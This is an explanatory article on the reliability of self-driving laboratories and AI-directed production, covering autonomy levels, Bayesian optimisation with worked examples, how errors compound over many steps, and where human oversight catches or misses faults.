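# Autonomous laboratories and AI-directed manufacturing: how reliable they are and what human oversight they need

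## What are self-driving laboratories and AI-directed production systems?

In a self-driving laboratory, also called an autonomous laboratory, software selects experiments, machines perform them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Most are built for chemistry and materials science, where the usual task is to find the recipe that gives the best value of some property. Fewer are built for biology. In AI-directed production, a learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from hand-written rules) sets the conditions of a manufacturing process, or accepts and rejects product, instead of only reporting to staff. Both run as closed loops, meaning that the system's own measurements determine its next action without a person passing them on.

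Someone who says that a self-driving laboratory or AI-directed production system "works" may mean that the machine ran, that the experiment or product was right, or that a person could have caught an error in time. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### One sample through the loop

Ada is a robot at the University of British Columbia that makes and tests thin films. *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019) describes using Ada to study spiro-OMeTAD, an organic material that carries positive charge through one type of solar cell. How easily the charge moves depends on how much cobalt salt is in the film and how long the film is heated, and the best combination is hard to predict from theory.

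The proposal comes from Phoenics, an optimisation program. Such programs maintain a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried experiments and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Phoenics alternates between trying unfamiliar conditions and refining promising ones. For each sample it outputs two numbers, the ratio of cobalt salt to spiro-OMeTAD (between 0 and 1) and a heating time. A second program, ChemOS, passes these to the Python code that runs the robot. That code contains the protocol, meaning the ordered, machine-executable instructions for an experiment.

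A robot arm with a gripper and a pipette makes each sample. It mixes the stock solutions and, within a minute, drops 0.1 millilitres onto a glass slide spinning at 1,000 revolutions per minute. After 60 seconds of spinning, it holds the slide in a stream of hot air for the requested time, then over a fan for three minutes. The arm then takes the slide to a camera, to spectrometers that record how much light the film reflects and transmits, and to a probe that measures how well it conducts. Software divides the conductance by the light that the oxidised spiro-OMeTAD absorbs to get what MacLeod and colleagues call "pseudomobility". Measuring true mobility normally requires a complete multilayer device, which is far too slow for the loop, so Ada maximises pseudomobility, a substitute that people designed. ChemOS returns the value to Phoenics, which updates its model and proposes the next sample.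 Each round takes about 20 minutes.

Two independent campaigns of 35 samples each took under 30 hours and arrived at the same optimum, about 0.4 parts cobalt salt and 75 seconds of heating. Each had one failed sample, a rate that MacLeod and colleagues call typical. This rate measures how reliably the machine ran. The agreement between the campaigns is evidence that the result was correct, though a fault common to both, such as a flaw in the pseudomobility formula, would also have made them agree.

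People prepared the stock solutions and cleaned the slides by hand, and they restocked the robot every seven samples. These tasks were planned, so they do not count as interventions, which are *unplanned* human actions needed to keep a run going or to correct it. A run can therefore have few interventions and still require a lot of labour. People also examined the photographs, but only after the experiments. In the second campaign, Phoenics first concentrated on heavily doped, long-heated films before moving to the better region. The photographs later showed why those films had looked good: at intermediate doses, heat had made the film pull away from the glass, and heavy doping prevented this. The camera had recorded the damage during the experiments, but the system did not use the photographs to choose the next sample.

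Ross King, who led the building of two early robot laboratories, describes the general cycle in much the same terms. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) adds that the cycle can break at every arrow in the diagram. Software may translate a sound experimental design into commands that make the equipment do something else. Even when the commands are right, the robot may not manage to carry them out. And the statistics may contain no mistakes yet fail to address what the experiment was meant to find out.

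### Automation, autonomy and remote operation

An automated system follows a fixed sequence. For example, a liquid handler, a robot that draws up and dispenses measured volumes of liquid, fills the same wells in the same order regardless of the last plate's results. A system becomes autonomous when a result changes its next action. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) defines autonomy more strictly, as automation that operates with resilience and independence in a complex, open environment. A robot on a fixed bench with two variables to adjust would probably not meet this definition.

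Most self-driving laboratories adapt the recipe from sample to sample, but their robots' movements follow a script, which may have no step for a vial that has tipped over. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) reviewed the robots in a range of these laboratories, including Ada, and concluded that most still work as structured automation, with little perception and little ability to handle errors on their own.

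*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) defines a cloud laboratory as a remotely controlled laboratory service that executes detailed commands its subscribers submit as code. Unlike in a self-driving laboratory, the scientist still designs the experiment. Technicians do the tasks that are too awkward to automate, in as standardised a way as they can. The drawback is that subscribers have difficulty finding out exactly how the service's machines handled a sample, or why a run failed.

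A self-driving laboratory can also use a cloud laboratory's robots. In 2024 a group led by Philip Romero, then at the University of Wisconsin, reported SAMPLE, software that chose enzyme variants and sent the orders to robots at a commercial cloud laboratory, Strateos. The robots assembled the genes, produced the proteins and tested them, and the software used the results to choose the next batch. According to Tobias and Wahab, SAMPLE found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12°C higher than the starting enzymes did, after searching less than 2% of the possible combinations.

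### Production: advice, adjustment, acceptance

The same factory software can be given quite different levels of control. At the lowest level, a model predicts how a batch will turn out and recommends a new temperature, and an operator decides whether to enter it. This arrangement is called "human in the loop" because a person must approve the action before it happens. Strictly, a system that only makes recommendations does not count as AI-directed production, but it effectively becomes AI-directed if the operator accepts every recommendation.

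At the next step, the model changes the temperature or flow itself, within limits that engineers have set. A human is then "on the loop", meaning that the action proceeds unless a person stops it. An interlock can enforce the limits. This is a device or rule, independent of the planning software, that blocks an action when a safety condition is not met. It protects against dangerous settings but does much less against poor ones, because a process can drift into making bad product even when every setting is within its permitted range.

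In the third arrangement, a model accepts or rejects each item, for instance by judging a camera image of it. Good items that the model rejects go into a scrap bin, where somebody can count them. But a bad item that it accepts leaves with the good ones, and a supervisor watching the line will not notice it. This is a silent failure, an error that raises no alarm and leaves a result that looks valid. To catch such errors, somebody has to check a sample of the accepted items by other means.

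Laboratories and factories also differ in how an unexpected reading should be interpreted. It may be the discovery in a laboratory, where the goal is to explore conditions nobody has tried, but it is first of all a warning in a factory, where the goal is to make the same thing every time.

### Levels of autonomy

The usual scale for grading a laboratory's autonomy is adapted from one for cars. SAE International, the automotive standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and Beal and Rogers adapted these levels to laboratories, with the investigator as the driver. The version below follows the five levels above zero that Tobias and Wahab describe.

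| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Nothing on its own | All the work |
| 1. Assisted operation | Single tasks, such as dispensing liquid | Set up each task and do the rest |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Offers help unprompted, such as drafting a protocol | Run the study and connect its steps |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Repeats cycles of experiment, routine analysis and redesign | Supply the hypotheses and step in for anomalies |
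| 4. High autonomy | Also writes protocols, draws conclusions and revises hypotheses | Supply the first hypotheses, goals and plans |
| 5. Full autonomy | Plans and runs research towards a broad goal | Set the goal, maintain and restock the machines |

Tobias and Wahab put most present self-driving laboratories at level 3, a few at level 4 and none at level 5.

The level roughly measures how much of the cycle runs without a person, but it omits much that matters for oversight. It does not show who chose the goal. At level 3, people picked both the quantity to maximise and the range to search, and a laboratory can be very good at maximising the wrong quantity. The level also gives little information about who refills the reagents, which people still do even at level 5. It is weakest on faults, because level 3 is defined as needing people to step in only for anomalies, which assumes that someone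 or something notices them. Nobody noticed Ada's damaged films until the run was over.

Authors also use the same level number to mean different things. Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, gives its own account of the levels in *What is an autonomous lab?*. At its level 3, people still analyse the data and plan the experiments, but they can submit the plan in ordinary language. That is closer to level 2 in the table above. Beal and Rogers place a mobile robot chemist at level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* lists one at level 4.

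One remedy is to score hardware and software separately, as in a two-way scheme that Tobias and Wahab also report. But the scheme then combines the two scores into an overall level, so laboratories that automate different things can again get the same level. A laboratory where a computer picks every experiment and people carry them all out by hand is at level 2, and so is one where people pick the experiments and a machine runs the whole workflow. Overseeing the first means checking the computer's choices, while overseeing the second means checking how the machine carries out the work.

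King favors keeping a single scale and reporting other properties alongside it, including reliability (how often errors occur and how severe they are) and risk (what a failure could lead to). In his view, a level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work. In 2020, Beal and Rogers raised a related concern that the best systems of the time were fragile, narrow and needed much preparation, like self-driving cars that had only driven on a closed test course.

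### A short history

DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragments produced when an instrument breaks molecules up. Its extension, Meta-DENDRAL, learned from examples the rules for interpreting the spectra. Both worked on data that chemists had already collected.

The date of the first closed loop depends on what counts as AI. Tobias and Wahab point to a 1982 separation system that adjusted its own solvents and a 1988 robot arm that tuned chemical reactions, and rate both at level 3. King dates the first AI system in direct control of laboratory equipment to 1990. Research on such loops then dropped off for a decade, while drug companies installed robots that followed scripts.

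Adam, which King's group reported in 2009, went further by forming its own hypotheses. Using a logical model of yeast metabolism, it looked for enzymes that yeast was known to have but whose genes had not been found. It then proposed candidate genes and tested each proposal by growing yeast strains that lacked the gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Manual experiments supported three of the 12, and published evidence supported six more.

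Adam also reached one conclusion that its builders call incorrect. After tests with 11 nutrients, it confirmed that a particular gene encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. The gene helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. (It may do both jobs; the question was open in 2010.) The readings may well have been sound, but Adam's model contained no such regulation, so the software could not consider it as an explanation. Sparkes and colleagues thought people were still better at noticing and correcting physical faults, such as flawed plasticware or a plate in the wrong position.

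Eve followed in 2015 and applied the method to drug discovery. It screened part of a compound library, retested the hits, learned how chemical structure relates to activity, and used that to choose further compounds in batches of 64. Its best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound first investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) states that the search among known drugs used only the screening and retesting modes, although reviews tend to credit the result to the learning loop. The paper made its case for intelligent selection through economic modelling. The TNP-470 result is therefore good evidence for Eve's robotics and assays, but weak evidence for its choice of experiments.

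Ada's results appeared in a journal in 2020, by which time materials scientists had several such laboratories. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* lists ARES, a system for growing carbon nanotubes, from 2016. These machines relied on specialised optimisers, each with a defined space to search. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic powders, followed in 2023. Since that year, researchers have also used agents, which are language models that plan steps and call tools or instruments to carry them out. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and write code that a cloud laboratory could execute. An agent needs less task-specific software, but King observes that it must also meet a higher standard of reliability, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce material or put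 someone in danger, while a false sentence is merely undesirable. Although King is an enthusiast, in 2026 he described current systems as working mostly within domains, instruments and goals that people had chosen for them.

### What makes a domain high-impact

A ruined slide of spiro-OMeTAD wastes 20 minutes, but other errors can injure people, reach patients, release hazardous material or mislead later research. A domain is high-impact if any of these can happen in it. Tobias and Wahab list toxic emissions, fires and explosions as risks in chemistry and materials, though they find it somewhat reassuring that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities. Small quantities are not as reassuring in biology, because an organism that escapes can multiply. In cloud laboratories, the person who understands the experiment is elsewhere and so is less likely to step in before a mishap.

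Errors in making a medicine can harm patients long after production ends, and a tablet with the wrong dose may look like any other to the patient who takes it. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally enforced quality rules for making medicines, therefore covers how a manufacturer makes and checks a drug as well as the finished product.

Misleading results don't injure anyone directly, but they can spread the furthest. Adam drew its candidate genes from a public database, and Sparkes and colleagues acknowledged that errors in the database would carry over into its hypotheses. They expected experiments to refute most of the bad ones. That safeguard can fail, as it did in the glutaminase case, where the experiments confirmed the hypothesis. If the result had entered a database unchallenged, the next laboratory to use it, human or robotic, would have treated it as fact.

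## How does such a laboratory choose and run its next experiment?

Phoenics, the program that chose Ada's films, is a version of Bayesian optimisation, an idea that dates from 1964. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe this as the most widely used method for picking the next experiment. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains that it suits problems where the experimenter can adjust up to about 20 quantities, has no formula linking the recipe to the result, and can run at most a few hundred trials because each one takes hours or costs money.

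### The surrogate model

A campaign begins with a few recipes spread across the permitted range. Once their results are in, the laboratory repeats a cycle:

1. The software fits a surrogate model to all the results so far.
2. For each candidate recipe, the model gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
3. An acquisition function combines those two numbers into a score for how worthwhile the experiment would be.
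4. The laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score and adds the result to the data.

When the budget runs out, the software reports either the recipe with the best measured result or the one with the best predicted result. The two can differ if the measurements are noisy.

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process. This starts from a prior, meaning an average and a standard deviation assumed before there are any data, and from a kernel, a rule that sets how strongly the results of two recipes correlate. The closer two recipes are, the higher the correlation. For a single noise-free measurement y, Frazier's general equations reduce to

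predicted mean = μ + r(y − μ)

standard deviation = σ√(1 − r²)

where μ and σ are the prior mean and standard deviation, and r is the correlation between the candidate and the measured recipe. Suppose the prior is a yield of 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the first experiment yields 60%. For a similar recipe, with r = 0.9, the prediction rises to 58% and the standard deviation falls to 6.5. For a very different one, with r = 0.1, the prediction is 42% and the standard deviation is still 14.9. One experiment therefore reveals a good deal about its neighbours and almost nothing about distant recipes.

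### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, or EI. It is the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as an improvement of zero. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula for normally distributed predictions, which in simpler notation is

EI = (m − b)F(z) + s f(z), with z = (m − b)/s

Here m and s are the candidate's predicted mean and standard deviation, b is the best result so far, and F and f are the standard normal distribution and density. The first term rises with the predicted mean and the second with the uncertainty, so a candidate can score well if either is high.

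For example, a laboratory may be trying to improve a reaction whose best yield so far is 70%. Candidate A has a predicted yield of 72% with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 1, so its expected improvement (EI) is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242, or about 2.2 points. Candidate B has a predicted yield of 68% with a standard deviation of 10. Its z is −0.2, so its EI is −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391, or about 3.1 points. The laboratory runs B because its EI is higher, even though its predicted yield is lower than both A's and the best yield so far.

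The laboratory chooses B because its possible gain is larger. A has an 84% chance of beating the current best yield of 70%, and B has only a 42% chance, but B would beat it by an average of 7.3 percentage points if it succeeded, compared with 2.6 for A. A chemist who sees only the predicted yields could easily think the choice of B was a mistake. To judge it, the chemist also needs the standard deviations and the current best.

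### What one bad reading can do

Now suppose that the laboratory runs another recipe, whose true yield is 62%, and a fault makes the instrument record 80%. The value of b jumps to 80. If the predictions for A and B stay as they were, the scores collapse:

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | EI with a best of 70% | EI with a false best of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 2 | 2.2 | Nearly 0 |
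| B | 68% | 10 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Some campaigns stop when no candidate is expected to improve the result by some minimum amount. If that minimum were two points, this campaign would end here without ever running B, and would report a 62% recipe as the best.

A campaign with a fixed budget would continue, but it would probably test the wrong recipes, because the false reading also enters the surrogate model and raises the predictions for similar recipes. In the one-measurement example above, replacing the reading of 60% with 80% raises the similar recipe's prediction from 58% to 76%. That recipe's expected improvement over 80% is then about 1.1 points, more than B's, so the laboratory tests it next because of a false reading.

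Disappointing results there will gradually pull the predictions back down, but b stays at 80 if the software sets it to the highest raw reading. Frazier points out that if the model assumes noise-free data, expected improvement is zero at every recipe already measured, so the standard algorithm will not recheck the reading. A false low reading may be even harder to correct, because the search moves away from that recipe and never collects the data that would contradict the reading.

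The simplest defence is to repeat any new best result before accepting it. Suppose the model in the one-measurement example now allows for measurement noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. After the single reading of 80%, it estimates the recipe's true yield at 76%. A repeat that reads 62% brings the estimate down to about 69%. That is still too high, because averaging keeps part of the error. But the two readings are 18 points apart, and noise of this size would typically separate them by only about 7, which suggests that one of them is wrong. A third reading near 62% would show that it was the 80% reading. Repeating every experiment would halve the number of recipes a laboratory can try, whereas repeating only each new best adds just a handful of runs.

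A better noise model also helps. According to Frazier, almost all work on Bayesian optimisation assumes that noise is normally distributed, has a constant spread and is independent between measurements. Under that assumption a wildly wrong reading is close to impossible, so the model changes its predictions to fit it. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) warns that extreme outliers can distort the model without limit and make the search fail, and develops algorithms intended to cope with outliers of any size.

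One alternative is Student's t-distribution, which allows for occasional extreme readings and so gives them less weight. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) tests it on curves that rise and then level off. Raising one reading on the plateau by three standard deviations moved the estimated plateau from 0.99 to 1.05 when the model assumed normal noise, but only to 1.03 with the t-distribution, a shift about a third smaller. The test refitted completed sets of 20 measurements, so it measured how much the outlier distorted the fit, but not how far it would have misled a search still in progress.

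Neither kind of noise model can distinguish a fault from a discovery, and a model that discounts extreme readings could cause the laboratory to miss a discovery. Such readings are therefore worth repeating even when the model is robust.

### From a choice to machine commands

The optimiser outputs only a short list of numbers. Suppose B stands for 0.5 millilitres of catalyst solution and ten minutes at 80°C. Several layers of software have to turn these numbers into movements of pumps and robot arms.

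The software should first check that the laboratory can carry out B. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of feasibility constraints: an ingredient may not dissolve, a liquid may be too thick for the pipetting system, or a setting may lie outside an instrument's operating range. Safety rules may forbid other combinations. If engineers know a constraint in advance, the software can exclude candidates that violate it before scoring the rest.

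The next step is to write the protocol. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes XDL, a format that stores a chemical procedure as a digital file that other laboratories can run. A protocol can be valid code and still specify the wrong experiment, for example if the recipe gives a volume in millilitres and the pump's software reads the same number as microlitres. A language model that writes the protocol can also introduce planning errors. Some systems, such as CLAIRify, use formal program verification, which tests a protocol against explicit rules before the equipment runs it. This can catch a missing step or a forbidden temperature, but not a wrong volume that the rules permit.

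A scheduler then sets when each device runs. Lee and colleagues contrast two approaches. AlabOS makes each task reserve every device it needs before it starts, so two tasks can't use the same robot arm at once. OCTOPUS, built for laboratories with several users, fits jobs into idle slots to keep equipment in use. Many laboratories still use simpler schedulers that run tasks one after another. Lee and colleagues also found that scheduling software does not yet fully account for safety and may schedule a heat-releasing reaction in an enclosed space without ventilation.

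Scheduling can also change the result of an experiment. If the arm is busy when B's ten minutes are up, the sample keeps heating. Chen and colleagues note that in soft materials, such as gels and polymers, the same nominal formulation can give different results depending on the order and timing of the steps. If the sample heats for fourteen minutes but the record shows the planned ten, the surrogate model is trained on the wrong heating time. HELAO, another system in the review by Lee and colleagues, guards against such mismatches by storing every command and parameter along with the results.

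Finally, each command has to reach an instrument in a form the instrument accepts. Manufacturers use different interfaces, so laboratories have usually written a separate translation program for each device. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has treated the cost of these custom-built platforms as a major obstacle to their adoption. Shared interfaces are meant to reduce that cost. With SiLA 2, a laboratory automation standard, an instrument describes its commands and readings in a common format so that any compatible program can use them. ChemOS 2.0, the successor to the software that ran Ada, is built on SiLA 2 and can recover from an error in one step without restarting the whole workflow. OPC UA is a similar standard used in factories.

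SiLA 2 predates language-model agents, but the Model Hardware Standard is designed for them. The AI company Anthropic developed the standard and released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026, according to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* explains that each device gets a driver with simple commands to read or write a value, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users describe the device in ordinary language, and the driver uses the description to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. If a user describes a limit wrongly, the file will presumably contain the wrong limit.

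An agent can issue these commands one at a time or combine them in a script. In one trial Claude, Anthropic's model, learned to align a laser by moving it and checking the beam through a camera, and then wrote a fixed script that aligned it with a single command. Such scripts make oversight easier because an engineer can read and test them before they are used again, which is much harder to do with decisions an agent makes as it goes along.

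The evidence so far comes from Anthropic and its partners, who report that the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, a controller that an agent developed restores a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time, though the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. At the drug company Genentech, however, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that errors caused by foaming protein samples were physical failures and not software bugs. A shared interface can deliver a correctly formatted command to the right device, but it doesn't ensure that the command is the right one or that the readings come from a calibrated instrument.

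### PoLARIS: 120 experiments in 12 hours

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, runs the whole loop in a set of narrow tubes. It makes nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick, from lead-free double perovskites, a family of light-emitting materials. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, researchers chose the starting chemicals and set the goal of the brightest possible emission. The software varied the amounts of the chemicals, the temperature and the reaction time. Each recipe flowed through the system as a small droplet that served as its own reaction vessel. Instruments automatically measured the droplet's optical properties, and the software used the measurements to choose later recipes. The results appeared in *Nature Communications* in May 2026.

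In one campaign, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of one every six minutes. Compact flow systems can reach such speeds partly because they connect injection, reaction and measurement directly, so robot arms have little to carry and schedulers have less to coordinate. The university says there are billions of possible recipes, so PoLARIS tried at most about one in eight million. Any inferences it made about the rest relied on the assumption, built into its surrogate model, that similar recipes behave alike.

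The 120 experiments are good evidence that the machine ran, but the claim that it found the best material of its kind needs more support. The announcement and the paper's abstract give no figures for failed droplets, repeated recipes or human interventions. They also don't compare the algorithm's choices with 120 recipes picked at random, a comparison that would show how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from speed. PoLARIS can also switch from searching to continuously producing material from the recipe it has found, so a falsely bright reading would waste more than a few droplets, because the system would go on to manufacture the wrong recipe.

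### When the selection itself goes wrong

An optimiser given only the permitted range of each ingredient can propose recipes that are impossible to make. Lee and colleagues note that software may suggest infeasible alloys if it treats each element's share as an independent variable, because the shares must add up to 100%. Engineers can build that rule into the search. They can also base the surrogate model's initial predictions on chemical knowledge. Researchers working on nickel–titanium alloys, for example, used a thermodynamic model as the prior mean.

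Other limits show up only when an experiment fails. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a laboratory that grows thin films while adjusting the temperature, the power and the flow of two gases. Some settings produced no usable film, which left the software no value to learn from. It recorded each failure as if it had given the worst value, which steered the search elsewhere. The search also tended to get stuck around settings that were only locally good, so the software adjusted the model's prior mean as the campaign went on.

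Recording failures as worst values works well when the recipe caused the failure. But if a gripper dropped a good film, the same rule would mark a good recipe, and to some extent similar recipes, as bad. Software therefore needs information about why a run failed, which is missing when, for example, no sensor detected a pipetting fault. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent has to decide after each failure whether to retry, change the protocol or avoid that region of the search space. Past data can help with this decision. *Accelerated AI development for autonomous materials synthesis in flow*, an earlier paper from North Carolina State University, used more than 1,000 perovskite syntheses to build a model that represents the failure rate and the infeasible regions as well as the results. A new campaign usually starts with far less data.

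A surrogate model can also be overconfident, meaning that its standard deviations are too small. Suppose the model had given candidate B a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10. With the true best of 70%, B's expected improvement would fall from 3.1 points to less than 0.01. The laboratory would then never run B, which is the only way to discover the error.

Overconfidence often comes from the kernel. Its parameters determine how quickly results can change from one recipe to the next, and the software usually estimates them from the same few experiments. Frazier notes that the standard estimate sometimes gives unreasonable values. If it makes the results look smoother than they are, the model will understate its uncertainty about recipes far from any measurement. Frazier suggests favouring plausible parameter values from the start, or averaging the predictions over many possible values. Neither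 helps much if results change abruptly, such as at a temperature where the product suddenly decomposes, because the method assumes that results vary continuously. Staff can check for overconfidence by saving each prediction before the experiment and counting how often the result falls outside the 95% range. If 12 results out of 40 fall outside, when about two should, the standard deviations are too small.

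Ada's peeling films illustrate another weakness of standard Bayesian optimisation, which, as Torresi and Friederich explain, assumes a fixed sequence of steps and learns only from the final measurement. It can't abandon a sample that already looks ruined, or use a photograph taken halfway through. They extend the method so that intermediate observations can change what happens next, but these observations have to be good substitutes for the final measurement. Lee and colleagues cite tests of a related method that mixes cheap and expensive sources of data. In those tests, the cheap source helped only if it cost less than a tenth as much as the expensive one and predicted its results closely (an R² above 0.8).

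All of these methods normally assume that a recipe would give the same result at the end of a campaign as at the beginning. But reagents age, instruments drift and room temperature changes. Suppose a light detector loses 1% of its sensitivity every hour. After 12 hours it reads about 11% low, so a recipe that is actually 8% brighter than the one from the first hour looks about 4% dimmer. More data would not correct this. The algorithm tries different kinds of recipes early and late in a campaign, so the surrogate model will attribute the detector's declining sensitivity to the recipes.

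Repeats can reveal drift if they are far enough apart in time. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* treats disagreement between duplicates as a sign of drift as well as of outliers, but two droplets measured six minutes apart would agree almost perfectly in the example above. A laboratory could instead measure references every hour or two, ideally both a stable stored sample, which tests the instrument alone, and a fresh sample made to a fixed recipe, which tests the instrument and reagents together. If the stored sample reads as usual and the fresh one is dimmer than usual, the detector is probably working, and the stock solutions are the first thing to check.

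## How is reliability measured, and how do small errors add up?

Engineers use several measures of reliability, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step error rate | Share of individual operations that go wrong | Errors that nobody detected |
| Run completion | Share of started runs that reach the end | Whether the results are right |
| Repeatability | Spread of results when the laboratory makes the same recipe again | Any error common to all the repeats |
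| Uptime | Share of scheduled time in which the system can work | How often it stops |
| Mean time between failures | Operating hours divided by the number of failures | How long each repair takes |
| Interventions per run | Number of unplanned human actions in a run | Planned labour, such as refilling |
| Unattended operating time | How long the system runs with nobody touching it | How much it gets done |

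Suppose a laboratory stops once every 50 hours on average, and staff restart it within half an hour. Its uptime is 99%. But if a stop is equally likely at any moment, a synthesis that needs 100 uninterrupted hours has only a 14% chance of finishing.

Volk and Abolhasani (2024) warn in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* that making one recipe several times in a row can bias the measured repeatability. They recommend running a random recipe before each repeat, which is closer to the conditions of a real search. Traces of the previous sample left in a tube, for instance, would then affect the repeats as they affect the other experiments in a search.

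Volk and Abolhasani describe a system's lifetime, or how long it can run, as either demonstrated or theoretical and either assisted or unassisted. Their droplet reactor could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, but one of its ingredients degraded within two days, and someone had to prepare a fresh supply. Its demonstrated lifetime was therefore a month assisted and two days unassisted. Many reactors built from narrow tubes could in theory run almost indefinitely if their chemicals never ran out, but most have demonstrated lifetimes of only hours. Volk and Abolhasani consider the average lifetime across trials more important than the longest.

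### What counts as a step or an intervention

At Argonne National Laboratory, robots mixed four dyes to match a target grey, photographed each mixture and used the result to choose the next. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) proposed this task as a standard test for self-driving laboratories. In the best run, the system made 128 mixtures in 8 hours 12 minutes and completed 387 commands without human help.

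Those last two figures can move in opposite directions. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that extra pipetting robots would raise the number of commands completed but might shorten the run. Similarly, a slower robot would lengthen the unattended time without being more reliable. A command counts as complete when the instrument performs its actions and reports success, so a pipette that draws up air and has no sensor to detect it will presumably report success too.

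Laboratories also define a step differently, so a per-step error rate means little without the definition. At Argonne, a command can include several consecutive actions by one instrument. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, count every call to an instrument function, such as setting the temperature of a heating block. For example, ten failures in 10,000 small steps is an error rate of 0.1%. If the software groups the same work into 2,000 commands and each failure falls in a different command, the rate is 0.5%.

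Intervention counts are also hard to compare, because laboratories differ in how much routine work they leave to people. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) uses the word "care" for the refilling, preparation and adjustment that people still do around automated equipment. Wu and colleagues report a run with no manual intervention "except for reagent replenishment", whereas the Argonne group built a robot to refill the dyes. Such runs are easier to compare when laboratories report both the hours of planned labour and the number of unplanned interventions.

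### The chance of a clean run

If each step goes wrong with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. Two steps in a row both succeed with probability (1 − p)², and n steps with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A procedure of 100 steps, each 99.9% reliable, therefore has about a 90% chance of running without error. Longer procedures fare much worse at the same error rate:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
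|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a run has n steps, each with probability p of an error, the expected number of errors is np. The chance of a clean run depends on this number, and is about 37% when np equals 1. A laboratory that makes its procedures ten times longer has to cut the error rate of each step to a tenth to keep the same chance of a clean run.

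The formula counts a run as failed if any step has an error, which is often too strict. If a robot arm arrives two seconds late, for example, the sample may still be fine.

### Detection and recovery

A machine can also detect an error and correct it, for example by picking up a dropped vial. Let d be the chance that it detects an error and r the chance that it then recovers. It corrects a share dr of its errors, so p in the formula becomes p(1 − dr). With an error rate of 0.1% and with d and r both at 90%, the effective rate falls to 0.019%. The chance of completing a 1,000-step run without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 83%.

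If the machine detects an error it can't correct, the run usually stops and somebody finds out, but if it doesn't detect the error, the run continues and nobody is alerted. The next table compares two laboratories that both have an error rate of 0.1%, run 1,000 steps and recover from 90% of the errors they detect. It assumes that an uncorrected error stops the run only if the machine has detected it.

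| | Detects 90% of errors | Detects 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the end | 91% | 95% |
| Runs that reach the end with no uncorrected error | 83% | 58% |
| Share of completed runs that contain a silent error | 10% | 39% |

The laboratory with the poorer detectors completes more of its runs because they miss errors that would have stopped a run. A buyer who compared only completion rates would choose the worse laboratory. Real detectors also raise false alarms, which this calculation does not include.

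### When errors share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the odds at the others. In laboratories, errors often aren't independent. Instrument drift can spoil many steps at once, and Chen and colleagues list two other causes that can do the same: reagents that vary between lots and protocols that introduce systematic effects.

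*Development and validation of automated methods for COVID-19 PCR Master Mix preparation* describes a testing facility where staff mixed the reagents for up to 6,144 virus tests by hand in one batch. None of the tests would work without the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA into DNA. Staff weighed the mixture to check it, but the volume of enzyme was too small for the scales to show whether it was missing. Someone would discover the mistake only when analysing the finished tests, and at an assumed £5 per test, losing a full batch would cost over £30,000. The facility developed a robotic method to prevent such mistakes, although a robot with the wrong instructions could repeat the same mistake in every batch.

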